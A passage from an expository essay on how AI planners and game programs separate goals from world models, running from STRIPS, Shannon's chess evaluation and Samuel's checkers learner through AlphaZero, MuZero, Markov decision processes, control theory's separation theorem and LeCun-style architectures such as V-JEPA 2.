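| D1 connects R1 to R2 | True | Kept | Kept |
| D2 connects R2 to R3 | True | Kept | Kept |
| BOX1 is a box | True | Kept | Kept |
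| Every door works in both directions | True | Kept | Kept |

The goal formula follows from the last column, with BOX1 as x, so STRIPS stops and returns the two operators as its plan. Shakey has not moved yet, and the states in the table are predictions. A separate program called PLANEX supervises the robot as it carries out the plan.

The procedure is close to GPS's, but it does not need a handmade table of differences. The unfinished proof serves as the difference, and the add lists show which operators could help complete it.

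### The frame problem

Most rows of the table are marked "kept", which was harder to achieve than it looks. Cordell Green, a colleague at SRI, had built a planner that worked entirely by logical proof. Each of his formulas named the state in which it held, so "box B is at place b" became "box B is at place b in state s". A rule for movement might be that if the robot is at x in state s, it is at y in the state that results from going from x to y.

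This rule does not cover the boxes, so logically they might have moved when the robot did. Green's system therefore needed another rule, under which an object stays where it is when the robot moves. A complete description needs one such rule for each pair of an action and a relation it doesn't change, so ten actions and ten relations could require nearly a hundred. The prover may then have to use these rules again at every step of a plan. The *frame problem* is the difficulty of specifying everything that an action does not change.

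STRIPS applies operators outside the logic. A simple procedure copies the state description, removes whatever matches the delete list and inserts the add list. Every other formula carries over without proof. Without the delete list, the second state in the table would have the robot in both R1 and R2. Fikes and Nilsson use the term "STRIPS assumption" for the convention that an operator affects only what its two lists mention.

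Derived facts make the convention awkward. If STRIPS has derived from the positions of two boxes that they are next to each other, moving one box also has to remove that fact. Fikes and Nilsson dealt with this by choosing a set of basic relations, such as position, and storing with each derived fact the basic facts it depends on. The delete lists then only have to cover the basic relations.

Looking back, Fikes and Nilsson call this solution to the frame problem "vague and flawed" and say that a satisfactory formal account took many years. STRIPS also assumed that only one action could happen at a time, that actions took effectively no time, and that only the planned actions changed anything. Later critics of planning criticized the use of these assumptions in settings that change quickly. PLANEX had already relaxed them a little by comparing the actual state with the plan after each step,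 and it could repeat a failed step or call for a new plan.

### Where one subgoal at a time fails

In the main example in the 1970 note, the goal is for box B to be at k and box C not to be at c. At the start the robot is at a, B is at b and C is at c. STRIPS works on C first, moving the robot to c and then applying "push C from c to y", leaving y unspecified. Pushing B to k requires the robot to be at b, so STRIPS sets y to b, and the final step pushes B from b to k. At the end the robot and B are at k, and C is at b. Either part of the goal could have come first, because neither push undoes the other.

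Stacking blocks leaves less room for error. Suppose block C is on block A, and A and B are on a table. A hand can lift only one block at a time, and only if nothing is on top of it. The goal is to have A on B and B on C. Gerald Sussman discussed this case in his doctoral work at MIT in 1973, and it became known as the *Sussman anomaly*.

A planner that starts with "A on B" moves C to the table and puts A on B, but then it cannot lift B without taking A off again. If it starts with "B on C", it can put B on C at once, because nothing covers either block. But A is then at the bottom of the pile, and the planner must take B off C to free it.

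| Subgoal taken first | Moves | Number of moves |
|---|---|---|
| A on B | C to table, A onto B, A to table, B onto C, A onto B | 5 |
| B on C | B onto C, B to table, C to table, A onto B, A to table, B onto C, A onto B | 7 |
| Neither finished before the other begins | C to table, B onto C, A onto B | 3 |

The best plan takes a step toward "A on B", completes "B on C", and then finishes "A on B". With the usual block-moving operators, STRIPS cannot produce this plan, because it moves C only to satisfy the precondition for putting A on B, and it applies an operator as soon as that operator's precondition holds. It can still reach the goal, because it tests the whole goal formula again after each operator it chose for the main goal, but its plan is longer than necessary. A planner that never undid an achieved subgoal would find no plan.

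Fikes and Nilsson acknowledge a related weakness in a footnote. STRIPS chooses operators by what they add and ignores what they delete. Putting A on B looks helpful because it adds a formula that the proof lacks, but the choice doesn't account for A also covering B.

### A goal that is a test

For STRIPS, the four questions about a system's goal have clear answers. A user supplies the goal formula, which is stored at the end of the list of goals attached to each branch of the search. STRIPS generates subgoals, such as having the robot in R2, but has no operation that rewrites the formula it received. The user can ask for a box in R3 instead of R1 without changing the operators or the description of the rooms.

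Learning expanded what STRIPS could do but did not affect its next goal. The 1972 system could generalize a successful plan and store it as a new operator. In a hypothetical example from Fikes and colleagues, a robot pushes a box to a window, climbs on it, closes the window and turns off a light. If the next task is to close a different window and lock a door, STRIPS can reuse the window-closing part of the first plan as a single step.

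A state either satisfies the goal formula or does not. The five-move and three-move plans for the blocks both reach states that satisfy it equally well, and so would a plan with fifty moves. STRIPS does use a score, based on features such as the number of remaining goals, to decide which unfinished branch to extend next, but the score does not rank finished states. Nothing outside the formula affects whether a state meets the goal. In the two-box example, C ends up at b only because the robot had to go there next. B is still there at that point, so the plan puts both boxes in the same place, which no formula rules out.

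The goal also stops applying once it is met. The planning loop terminates if the main goal holds. During execution, PLANEX checks after each action whether the goal is already true before considering whether any steps remain, so it can skip steps that chance has made unnecessary. But if someone pushes the box back into R2 an hour after Shakey has finished, STRIPS does not plan again until a user resets the task. GPS also stops when it reaches its goal, though Newell notes that one can restart it on a solved problem to obtain a different proof.

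Subgoals are even more temporary. In the box plan, "the robot is in R2" is true for one step and false by the end, and STRIPS does not need to keep it true.

### Simon on good-enough choices and on constraints

Herbert Simon, who helped create GPS, had already questioned whether people choose by maximising. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), he argued that people lack the information and computing capacity to evaluate every option. He proposed that they divide outcomes into satisfactory and unsatisfactory, look at options in turn and take one with a satisfactory outcome. Someone selling a house might regard $15,000 as acceptable and take an offer above it without estimating what every possible buyer would pay. A chess player who sees a forced mate usually plays it without checking for another. Simon soon named this behaviour *satisficing*.

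Like Simon's chooser, GPS and STRIPS stop at the first result that meets their standard, but the standard is set differently. Simon suggested that a person's aspiration level rises when satisfactory options are easy to find and falls when they are hard to find, so the house seller may accept $14,000 after a bad month. STRIPS does not adjust its goal formula. If it cannot find a plan that satisfies the formula, it reports failure.

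One could describe the STRIPS goal as a utility function that gives 1 to every state that passes the test and 0 to every other state. When each action has a single known result, maximising this function and satisfying the test both mean finding a plan that works, but under uncertainty they can differ. Suppose that the box is in R1 with probability 0.99 after the push. An agent that maximises the function's expected value will check again, or push the box further from the door, if doing so raises the probability to 0.999 and the function does not penalise the extra actions. An agent that regards 0.95 as good enough will stop after the first push.

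Simon returned to the nature of goals in *On the Concept of Organizational Goal* (1964), where he argued that an acceptable course of action usually has to meet many requirements, and that singling out one of them as "the goal" is somewhat arbitrary. It is more accurate to call the whole set the goal. One requirement may seem more like a goal than the rest because people use it to generate options, which they then test against the others.

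The two-box problem fits this account. The formula requires B to be at k and C not to be at c, and neither requirement has priority. But STRIPS has to start its search from one of them, and with the blocks, that choice determines whether the solution takes five moves or seven.

STRIPS can handle only some of the requirements Simon had in mind, because its goal formula, like the delivery robot's goal test, applies only to states. Suppose a user wants the robot to fetch the box without ever entering R3. The final state does not record the robot's route, so someone would have to rewrite GOTHRU and PUSHTHRU, either to forbid entering that room or to add a formula recording each visit, which the goal could then refer to.

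## Game programs: tree search with an evaluation function

STRIPS plans as if only the robot could change anything, and it searches until it finds a state that passes the goal test. But in chess, an opponent makes every second move, and checkmate is much too far from the opening position for any search to reach. Programs for chess and similar games therefore rank positions by a score that stands in for winning. AI researchers have long used such programs as a test bed. Ensmenger (2011) writes in *Is chess the drosophila of artificial intelligence?* that computer scientists have compared chess to the fruit fly since the mid-1960s, as a simple and familiar subject whose study should yield knowledge about more complex ones.

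### Shannon's design

The basic design comes from Claude Shannon, the Bell Laboratories mathematician who founded information theory. In *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950), Shannon chose chess partly because its allowed moves and ultimate goal (checkmate) are sharply defined.

A chess program uses a stand-in score because calculating a position's true value would take too long. With perfect play by both sides, every position is a win for White, a win for Black or a draw, and a program could in principle find out which by working back from the ends of all possible games. But a typical position has about 30 legal moves, so one move by each side gives about 1,000 possibilities, and a 40-move game gives about 10^120 variations. At one variation per microsecond, choosing the first move would take over 10^90 years. A table listing the correct move for every position, like the 40-entry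 table that could replace the delivery robot's route finder, would need roughly 10^43 entries.

Shannon's program instead looks a few moves ahead and applies an *evaluation function*, a formula that scores a position the search cannot follow to the end:

f(P) = 200k + 9q + 5r + 3(b + n) + p − 0.5(d + s + i) + 0.1m + …

Each small letter stands for White's total minus Black's. The letters k, q, r, b, n and p refer to kings, queens, rooks, bishops, knights and pawns; d, s and i to doubled, backward and isolated pawns, which are weaknesses; and m to *mobility*, the number of legal moves a side has. Shannon offered the formula only as an illustration and called 0.5 and 0.1 rough estimates.

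To choose a move for White, the program lists White's moves, then Black's replies to each, and scores the resulting positions. It assumes that Black will pick the reply with the lowest score, and it plays the move whose lowest score is highest. This procedure, called *minimax*, extends to any number of moves. In Shannon's example, White has three moves and Black has three replies to each. The worst cases for White's moves are +1, −7 and −6, so White plays the move that guarantees at least +1. The program does not estimate how likely Black is to overlook the reply that leads to −7. Minimax puts all the weight on the worst reply, whereas an expected-utility maximiser would weight each reply by its probability.

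The delivery robot's three components are separate pieces of code here. Shannon outlined ten subprograms, T0 to T9. T0 takes a position and a move and returns the resulting position. T1 to T7 list the legal moves. Together, these eight form an exact world model, at least of the rules. T8 calculates f(P), and T9 does the maximising and minimising. T0 to T7 can play legal chess on their own by picking moves at random, and Shannon could usually checkmate such a player in four or five moves. A programmer can rewrite T8 without changing the rest. Shannon noted that placing high values on positional weaknesses would change the machine's style of play.

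The simplest version of the design is slow and prone to misjudging positions. Looking three moves ahead for each side requires about 10^9 evaluations, which at a microsecond each takes more than 16 minutes per move. If the search stops just after White captures a queen, the score puts White nine points ahead, although Black is about to recapture. Shannon proposed following captures and checks until the position settles, and skipping variations that look pointless.

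### Where the score and the result part

People build a chess program to win games, but the program ranks its moves by f(P), a score for the position P. Shannon linked this score to winning by giving the king a value of 200, more than all the other terms could add up to, and he described checkmate as "artificially included" in this way.

A small endgame shows how the evaluation can fail to match the result of the game. White has a king on f7 and a queen on a6, Black has only a king on h8, and it is White's turn. Moving the queen to h6 is checkmate. Moving it to g6 leaves Black with no legal move but not in check, which is *stalemate* and therefore a draw. *Computer Chess Programming as told by C.E. Shannon in the year 1950* (Hsu, 2025) uses that drawn position to illustrate stalemate. Both moves leave White a queen ahead, with 26 possible moves to Black's none, so the formula gives the win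 and the draw the same score, 9 + 0.1 × 26 = 11.6.

The 200 points for the king do not help, because they would count only if the search reached a position with a king missing, and T7 discards any move that leaves a player's own king in check. A working program therefore needs a separate test for the end of the game. With that test, the program would choose checkmate whenever its search reached it. Beyond the search depth, the program relies on f(P) alone. Hsu illustrates the resulting *horizon effect* with a line of play that gains a lot of material within the search depth and loses the king just after.

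Since a system's goal is whatever ranks its choices, the goal of Shannon's program is f(P), and the result of the game counts only when the search can reach it. But f(P) is an odd goal because it is as much a belief about chess as a desire. The queen's value of 9 summarises many games in which an extra queen helped someone to win, and Shannon said that such principles have only "a kind of statistical validity". For a human player, winning the queen is an instrumental goal. The program has no step that derives the queen's value from winning, so until checkmate comes within the search's range, it pursues material as if for its own sake.

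This also limits how separate T8 is from the rest of the program. A programmer can replace either without editing the other, but a score that suits one set of rules may suit another badly. Hsu notes that stalemate is a win in Chinese dark chess. If Western chess had the same rule, trapping a lone king would be worth more and f(P) would be a poorer guide.

### Learning the score

Shannon considered adding a higher-level program that would adjust the evaluation function's coefficients based on the results of past games, though he thought the methods then available were impractical. Later programs learned their evaluation functions, and MuZero also learned its world model.

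| Program | How it predicts the next position | What people supplied for scoring | What the program learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shannon's outline | Written rules | Every term and coefficient | Nothing |
| Samuel's checkers program | Written rules | The piece-advantage term and a list of 38 others | Which 16 of the 38 to use, and their weights |
| Deep Blue | Written rules | Thousands of features, with mostly hand-tuned weights | Little |
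| AlphaZero | Written rules | The value of a win, a draw and a loss | The scores of unfinished games, and which moves to examine |
| MuZero | A learned model | The rewards | Both of these, and the model |

Arthur Samuel of IBM worked on checkers (draughts), whose rules are simpler than those of chess. His *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959) reported that a computer could learn in 8 or 10 hours of play to beat the person who had programmed it. The program used minimax with a weighted sum of features, and it improved the weights by playing against itself. One copy, Alpha, changed its weights during play, while another, Beta, kept its weights fixed for a whole game. After each move, Alpha compared its earlier score for a position with the score it now got by looking ahead. If the new score was higher, the terms that had favoured the earlier position needed more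 weight. Beta took over Alpha's formula when Alpha won a game or, in later tests, a majority of games.

Samuel's program could change most of its evaluation function as it ran, but not the term for piece advantage, which treated having more pieces than the opponent as good. Samuel explained that if the sign of this term were reversed, the program would play "give-away" checkers, and learning would only make it better at giving pieces away. He described the term as one of the instructions that define the machine's task. In a footnote, he mentioned that fixing the term also prevented another problem. A score that learns only to agree with its own later values can succeed by measuring something that never changes, such as the number of squares on the board.

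The program tested for the true goal of checkers, leaving the opponent unable to move, separately from the formula. Even an exact test of that kind was not enough in another version of the program, which memorised positions and their scores. With two kings against one, nearly every move still leads to a win eventually, so the scores gave the program no basis for choosing the direct route. The goal formula in STRIPS likewise does not distinguish a three-move plan from a fifty-move one. In checkers, Samuel reduced a score slightly for each step between the current position and the position the score came from, so that the program would choose quick wins and slow defeats.

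After the first 28 games in which Samuel's checkers program learned by adjusting weights, opponents described it as a better-than-average player, but it still could not win with two kings against one in a double corner. Samuel's later paper, *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II*, reported that the program had improved greatly but could not outplay checkers masters.

IBM's Deep Blue reached championship level mainly through fast search and human effort. It lost a match to world champion Garry Kasparov in 1996 and beat him 3.5 to 2.5 the next year, according to Stanford University's account. Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2001), in *Deep Blue*, attribute the win to several factors, including a single-chip search engine, large-scale parallel computing, deeper search of selected lines and a complex evaluation function. That function had about 8,000 features, and its designers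 tuned most of the weights by hand. Dennett argues in MIT Technology Review's *Higher Games* that this reliance on human work does not make Deep Blue fundamentally different from Kasparov, who also inherited a vast amount of analysis from players, coaches and books.

### AlphaZero and the result as a training target

DeepMind's AlphaZero replaced the handwritten formula with a neural network. For each position, the network produces a *value*, which estimates the result of the game, and a *policy*, which here gives a probability to each move. The program combines them in a Monte Carlo tree search. Each simulation starts from the current position and follows moves that have a high average value so far, or that have a high policy probability and the search has rarely tried. When it reaches a new position, the network estimates the value, and the program uses that estimate to update the average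 for every move on the path. After 800 simulations, the program picks its move according to how often the search tried each one.

The program trains by playing against itself. After each game, the learning algorithm adjusts the network so that its policy moves closer to the search's visit counts and its value moves closer to the actual result. The improved network then makes the search stronger. *Learning to Play* (2026) reports that the resulting programs beat the strongest existing ones in Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess). *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) reports that the chess version examined about 80,000 positions per second, compared with 70 million for its opponent Stockfish.

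AlphaZero still has exact rules. According to *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019), its search uses them to find the position after a move, to rule out illegal moves and to recognise the end of a game. When the search reaches the stalemate with the queen on g6, the program scores it as a draw under the rules and does not use the network's estimate. In unfinished positions the network's score can be wrong, but it estimates the result of the game directly. Material affects the score only in so far as the network has learned that it affects who wins.

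This brings the score closer to the result but makes the goal harder to replace. If someone wanted AlphaZero to play give-away chess, in which each side tries to lose its pieces, the code for moving pieces could stay largely the same. But the network's values come from games in which both sides tried to win, and its policy directs the search toward moves that helped them win. The network would have to learn again from new games, whereas in Samuel's program changing one sign would be enough.

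### MuZero and a model built for one purpose

MuZero, which Schrittwieser and colleagues also developed at DeepMind, has no written rules inside its search. It learns three functions:

- A *representation* function turns past observations, such as images of a board or a video-game screen, into a hidden state, which is an array of numbers.
- A *dynamics* function takes a hidden state and a possible action, and returns a predicted reward and the next hidden state.
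- A *prediction* function takes a hidden state and returns a policy and a value.

The search works as in AlphaZero, except that it moves from one hidden state to another. To train the model, the algorithm takes a recorded stretch of play, feeds in the actions that the program actually took, and compares the predictions with what followed. The quantity it minimises is

Σₖ [error(uₖ, rₖ) + error(zₖ, vₖ) + error(πₖ, pₖ)] + c‖θ‖²,

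where k runs from 0 to 5 steps ahead. The predicted reward r should match the observed reward u, the predicted value v should match the later return z, and the predicted policy p should match the search's policy π. The last term discourages large parameters θ. Nothing in the formula compares a hidden state with the real board or screen. Schrittwieser and colleagues state that hidden states need not match the true state of the environment or contain enough information to reconstruct an observation.

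People still supply the search procedure and the rewards, which are wins, draws and losses in board games and points in video games. The environment also provides the legal moves in the current position, but not in the positions the program reaches in its search. The network even has to learn the end of the game, because the search treats finished positions like any others. For chess, the designers gave the network the last 100 board positions so that it could predict draws correctly.

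MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi and did slightly better in Go. Across 57 Atari video games, its median score was 2,041% of a human tester's, compared with 1,921% for R2D2, the previous best program. It beat R2D2 in 42 of the games. It also played well in the Atari games with a single simulation per move, which amounts to following the policy network alone. Researchers have since investigated whether chess networks that play without an outer search look ahead internally.

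The training formula matters more than the scores for the picture of an agent with a replaceable goal. Shannon's T0 would describe chess correctly whatever the player's goal. MuZero's model learns only through reward, value and policy, all of which depend on the goal. Two different board positions that always lead to the same rewards, values and policies could therefore share one hidden state.

Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give this idea a precise form. Given a policy π and a function v that assigns a value to each state, one can update the value of a state s by

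𝒯v(s) = E[r(s, A) + γ v(S′)],

where A is the action that π selects, S′ is the next state according to the model, r is the reward, and γ is a discount on later rewards. Two models are *value equivalent* for a given set of policies and value functions if they always produce the same updates. They may disagree about everything else.

For example, suppose the delivery robot loses one point per metre, with no discounting. When it goes the 5 metres from the laboratory to the kitchen, it ends up beside the sink half the time and beside the fridge the other half. The sink and the fridge are each 8 metres from the office and 4 metres from each other. In a simplified model, the robot always ends up beside the sink.

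| Destination | Value at the sink | Value at the fridge | Update with the true model | Update with the simplified model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office | −8 | −8 | −5 − 8 = −13 | −5 − 8 = −13 |
| Fridge | −4 | 0 | −5 − 2 = −7 | −5 − 4 = −9 |

The simplified model is as good as the true one for deliveries to the office, but it gives a wrong answer when a user changes the destination to the fridge, even though the building hasn't changed.

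Grimm and colleagues prove that the set of value-equivalent models shrinks as one adds policies and value functions, and that only a perfect model works for all of them. With 10 states and 2 actions, the transition probabilities have 180 independent dimensions. A model that gives correct updates for five independent value functions, under policies that cover both actions, can still vary in up to 100 of them. In small test problems, models trained for value equivalence generally led to better policies than models trained to predict the next state, especially when the models had little capacity. Ignoring irrelevant details left more capacity for what mattered to the task, an advantage that *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) also emphasises.

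It is less certain how far this describes MuZero. Grimm and colleagues present MuZero as an approximate case and call their account a conjecture. They also note that MuZero, unlike the similar systems they compare it with, trains on both many policies and many functions, which by their theorem should make its model more complete. In Go, the learned model supported searches up to about 100 times longer than those used in training and performed as well as a perfect simulator. In Atari, performance stopped improving at around 100 simulations. *What model does MuZero learn?* (2023) finds that planning with the model can improve existing policies only to a limited extent, and speculates that the model may serve mainly to provide a better representation of values and policies. But the experiments of Schrittwieser and colleagues keep the reward that the model was trained on. Testing how separable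 MuZero's goal and world model are would require changing the reward after training, keeping the model, and measuring how well the search performs.

### The queen that comes out early

An observer who sees only a program's games has to infer its goals from its moves. Dennett discussed an example in his essay *A Cure for the Common Code?* (1977). A chess programmer complained that a rival's program believed in bringing its queen out early. The description was useful because an opponent could expect to spend the opening chasing that queen around the board, but the program contained no explicit representation of such a belief.

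Shannon's formula can produce the same habit. Suppose each side has opened by moving its king's pawn two squares, and White's program looks only one move ahead. Moving the queen to h5 gives White 39 possible moves and Black 26, so the mobility term adds 1.3 points. Moving a knight to f3, a standard developing move, gives White 27 and Black 29, for a score of −0.2. The program chooses the queen move, since no other move scores higher. Its search stops before Black's reply, so it misses that Black can attack the queen while developing pieces. The formula has no term for bringing the queen out, and its mobility term applies to every piece.

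One could equally say that the program wants to keep its queen, and that description does correspond to a stored value, the coefficient 9. This description and the claim that the program wants to bring its queen out early both predict its moves, so its games alone would not show which one names a stored value. The difference appears when someone tries to change the behaviour. A programmer can lower the 9 directly, but to stop the early queen moves, the programmer has to work out that they come from the mobility term and the shallow search, and then change one of those. An observer who thought the early queen moves were a goal in themselves would expect them to continue after such a change.

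Dennett used the complaint about the queen to argue that a system can have a belief or a preference without an explicit internal statement of it. Anyone can check whether Shannon's program contains such a statement by reading T8. AlphaZero's network has no coefficient for the queen or for mobility, so finding the source of a similar habit would require experiments on the network.

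## Planners that maximise expected utility over time

STRIPS treats all plans that reach its goal as equally good, and it assumes that every step will work. A person planning an errand would also consider how much time and money each plan takes and how likely it is to fail. In 1977, Jerome Feldman and Robert Sproull showed how a planner with a utility function could take both into account.

### The hungry monkey

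Feldman and Sproull (1977), in *Decision Theory and Artificial Intelligence II*, used a standard puzzle of the time, in which a hungry monkey must push a box under some hanging bananas and climb up to reach them. The operators (walk, push, climb and consume) have preconditions, add lists and delete lists, as in STRIPS, and the goal is the formula FED. With four boxes in the room, four plans satisfy the goal.

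Feldman and Sproull gave being fed a utility of 200 and gave each step a cost. For box B, walking there costs 13, pushing it 36, climbing 20 and eating 5, so a successful meal is worth 126. But some boxes are cardboard and collapse. Suppose a box is wooden with probability 0.8, and the monkey gives up after a collapse, having spent 69. The plan's expected utility is

0.8 × 126 + 0.2 × (−69) = 87.

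This was the highest figure of the four boxes. Box C would overtake B if its probability of being wooden were more than 0.11 higher than B's.

The planner then looks for changes to the plan that raise its expected utility. Adding a recovery plan, in which the monkey clears away the wreckage and tries box C, raises it from 87 to 96. A perfect test of whether each box is wooden, with no penalty for using it, would raise it to 121. A more realistic test, thumping box B from close by, carries a penalty of 10 and raises the original 87 only to 88. Inspecting the box from across the room carries a penalty of 20, gives the wrong answer one time in ten and lowers the figure to 69. The best combination of tests and recovery plans reaches 105.

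The goal here consists of the 200 and the cost functions, which Feldman and Sproull kept separate from the operators and described as "localized and easily modifiable". They also suggested that the system could adjust some of these numbers itself when people complained about its behaviour, in which case its objective would no longer be fixed.

### Markov decision processes

The monkey's task ends with a meal, but a delivery robot may work indefinitely, and listing every possible failure would produce an endless tree. The mathematician Richard Bellman developed a compact way to describe such problems in the 1950s. A *Markov decision process* has five components:

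- a set of states;
- a set of actions;
- transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a), the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′;
- a *reward* R(s), a number that the agent collects at each step it spends in state s;
- a discount γ between 0 and 1, which makes a reward one step later worth γ times as much.

"Markov" means that the chances of the next state depend only on the present state and action, and not on how the agent got there. The agent's aim is to maximise the expected value of R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) and so on. The value V(s) of a state is the most it can expect to collect from there, and it satisfies the *Bellman equation*:

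V(s) = R(s) + γ maxₐ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′),

where the sum runs over the possible next states s′.

Suppose the delivery robot moves between a kitchen and an office. Each minute it can stay, which always works, or try the door between them, which sticks. Trying the door gets it from the kitchen to the office with probability 3/4, and from the office to the kitchen with probability 1/4. The reward is 1 for each minute in the office and 0 in the kitchen, and the discount factor γ is 0.8.

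We can guess the best behaviour, solve for the values and then check the guess. Suppose the robot should try the door from the kitchen and stay in the office once it is there. Then V(office) = 1 + 0.8 V(office), so V(office) = 5, and V(kitchen) = 0.8 × (3/4 × 5 + 1/4 × V(kitchen)), so V(kitchen) = 3.75. Staying in the kitchen for a minute instead would be worth 0.8 × 3.75 = 3, and trying to leave the office would be worth 1 + 0.8 × (1/4 × 3.75 + 3/4 × 5) = 4.75. Both are lower than the values above, so the guess was right.

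If a user moves the reward to the kitchen and leaves the door unchanged, the same method gives V(kitchen) = 5. The equation for the office is V(office) = 0.8 × (1/4 × 5 + 3/4 × V(office)), so V(office) = 2.5.

| Room with the reward | Value of the kitchen | Value of the office | Best action in the kitchen | Best action in the office |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 3.75 | 5 | Try the door | Stay |
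| Kitchen | 5 | 2.5 | Stay | Try the door |

The reward R and the transition probabilities P are exactly separable, since anyone can combine these probabilities with any reward on the same two states and the Bellman equation will have exactly one solution. The values and the best actions depend on both R and P, so a robot that had stored only the top row of the table could not work out the bottom one. In MuZero, the model is not guaranteed to be separable from the reward, because training shapes the model itself around reward and value.

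### Why the reward never changes

The same value function V appears on both sides of the Bellman equation. This is valid only if a state, such as being in the kitchen, is worth as much next minute as it is now, which requires the reward, the transition probabilities and the discount to stay the same. The formalism assumes a *stationary* reward, but this is not evidence that real agents have unchanging goals.

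A modeller can usually keep the reward function R fixed even when the goal seems to change. Suppose the office worker redirects the robot from time to time. The state can then record her current order as well as the robot's room, which makes four states, and the reward can be 1 whenever the room matches the order. The transition probabilities now cover her changes of mind, and her order, which most people would call the robot's goal, is part of the robot's world model. If some action made her more likely to order the robot to the room it was already in, that would raise the action's value in the equation.

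The robot's actions cannot change the reward function R, because R is not part of the state. The robot therefore keeps the same objective by the definition of the problem.

### When the agent cannot see the state

An agent often has to infer its state from unreliable observations. Suppose the robot starts in the kitchen and tries the door once, which gives it a 0.75 chance of now being in the office. Its camera then reports a desk, which it does 80% of the time in the office and 40% of the time in the kitchen, where the counter looks like a desk. Multiplying the probability of each room by the chance of that report gives 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.6 for the office and 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.1 for the kitchen, so the probability that the robot is in the office rises to 0.6/0.7, or 6/7.

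In general, if b(s) is the probability of each state before action a, the probability after observing o is

b′(s′) ∝ P(o | s′) Σ P(s′ | s, a) b(s),

where ∝ means that one rescales the results to add up to 1. The reward does not appear. The robot's goal influenced its decision to try the door, but the robot knows that it tried the door, and its reason for doing so is no further evidence about where it is. One robot rewarded for being in the office and another rewarded for being in the kitchen, with the same history, would both arrive at 6/7.

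The exception is when the reward is also an observation. If the robot observes a reward of 1 and knows that only the office gives one, it knows it is in the office. The update then has to include R, as it does for AIXI in unknown environments.

Control engineers build on this independence. *Sensor Management in Multi-Stage Stochastic Control Problems with Imperfect State Information* (2025) describes how the best controller can consist of an estimator, which turns observations into a probability distribution over states, and an actuator, which turns that distribution into an action. The actuator generally needs the whole distribution, but in one important case it needs only a single best estimate.

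That case is *linear-quadratic-Gaussian* control. The next state and the sensor reading are linear functions of the present state and action, plus random noise with a bell-shaped distribution, and the cost is quadratic. A one-dimensional example is a robot trying to stay on a painted line. Its distance x from the line changes by its own movement u plus a random disturbance, its sensor reads x plus an error, and each step costs x² + ru², where r is the price of movement. The *separation theorem*, which *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) proves for problems with a finite horizon, establishes that the best rule is

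u = −L x̂.

Here x̂ is the estimate of x from a standard procedure called the Kalman filter, and L is the correction that would be best if the robot could see x exactly. Only the calculation of L uses the costs, and only the calculation of x̂ uses the noise.

Suppose the disturbances have a variance of 1, the sensor errors have a variance of 2, and r is 2. Once the calculations settle, the filter moves its prediction halfway towards each new reading, and L is 1/2.

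| Change | Prediction | Sensor reading | Estimate | Movement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 cm | 8 cm | 6 cm | −3 cm |
| Movement becomes dearer (r = 6), so L = 1/3 | 4 cm | 8 cm | 6 cm | −2 cm |
| Sensor becomes worse (error variance 6), so the filter moves a third of the way | 4 cm | 8 cm | 5.3 cm | −2.7 cm |

The proof splits the expected cost into a part that the choice of movement cannot affect, which includes the cost of estimation errors, and a squared term that is zero when u = −Lx̂.

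Proving the theorem took some care. *The Separation Principle in Stochastic Control, Redux* (2011) argues that early treatments often overlooked the complications that nonlinear control rules introduce. *Mean Field approach to stochastic control with partial information* (2019) attributes the result to the linear equations and quadratic cost, and shows that the starting state need not have a Gaussian distribution.

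### Goals that shape the model

The robot on the painted line cannot make its sensor more accurate. When an agent's actions do affect how much it learns, it may be worth taking a worse action now to get a better estimate later. *Sub-optimality of the Separation Principle for Quadratic Control from Bilinear Observations* (2025) studies systems whose readings depend on the product of the state and the action. The filter and the correction rule are both still available, but combining them no longer gives the best controller.

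Feldman and Sproull's monkey faces a simpler version of the problem when it doesn't know where the boxes are. They divide the room into squares and let the planner choose which one to inspect. The value of inspecting a square is the chance of finding a box there times the utility of the best plan that would use it, minus the utility lost by looking. A monkey that wanted to sleep would have no use for a box and would not look for one. Two monkeys with the same initial beliefs and the same rule for updating them would thus end up with different maps of the room, each justified by the evidence that monkey had gathered, because their goals led them to look in different places.

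A designer's choice of what to include has a similar effect. Feldman and Sproull warn that too precise a model would turn planning into a huge simulation, and theirs omits details such as the colour of the boxes. As with the delivery robot's map, no goal can refer to what the model leaves out. Once the states of a Markov decision process are chosen, its transition probabilities do not depend on the reward, but people usually choose the states with some range of tasks in mind.

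### Keeping the parts separate by design

Some current research tries to build trained systems with the same division. *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (LeCun, 2022) proposes an architecture with six modules. According to LeCun's slides from a talk that April, a perception module estimates the state of the world, a world model predicts future states, a cost module computes "discomfort", and an actor finds the best sequence of actions. The other two modules are a short-term memory and a configurator. The cost module has an intrinsic cost, which designers fix, and a critic, which learns to predict that cost in future states, much as AlphaZero's network learns to predict the result of a game. *Safety Implications of LeCun's path to machine intelligence*, a commentary, points out that the actor and the intrinsic cost are the only components that are not trained neural networks.

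The configurator complicates the division between the world model and the cost, because a new task may change both. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* explains that the configurator prepares the other modules for each task, possibly by adjusting their parameters.

In *V-JEPA 2*, Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) at Meta built a narrower system along these lines. They first trained a network on more than a million hours of video to predict an internal description of the missing part of a clip, an array of numbers, rather than its pixels. They then froze this network and trained a predictor on under 62 hours of video of a robot arm that people controlled remotely. The predictor takes a description of the current scene and an action, and produces a description of the next scene. The training used no rewards and no labels showing what the operators were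 trying to do or whether they succeeded.

The goal enters only when the robot plans. A user supplies an image of the desired result, and the frozen network converts it into a description z_g. The planner then looks for the actions that minimise

‖P(actions; current state) − z_g‖₁,

where P is the predicted description and the bars stand for the sum of absolute differences. It samples many action sequences, keeps those that come closest, samples again around them, and repeats. The robot carries out the first action and the planner starts again from the new camera image. To change the goal, the user supplies another picture, and every parameter of the world model stays the same.

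Assran and colleagues tested the system on robot arms in two laboratories absent from the training data, running each task ten times in each laboratory. They compared it with Octo, a network that maps images and a goal directly to actions.

| Task | V-JEPA 2's planner | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
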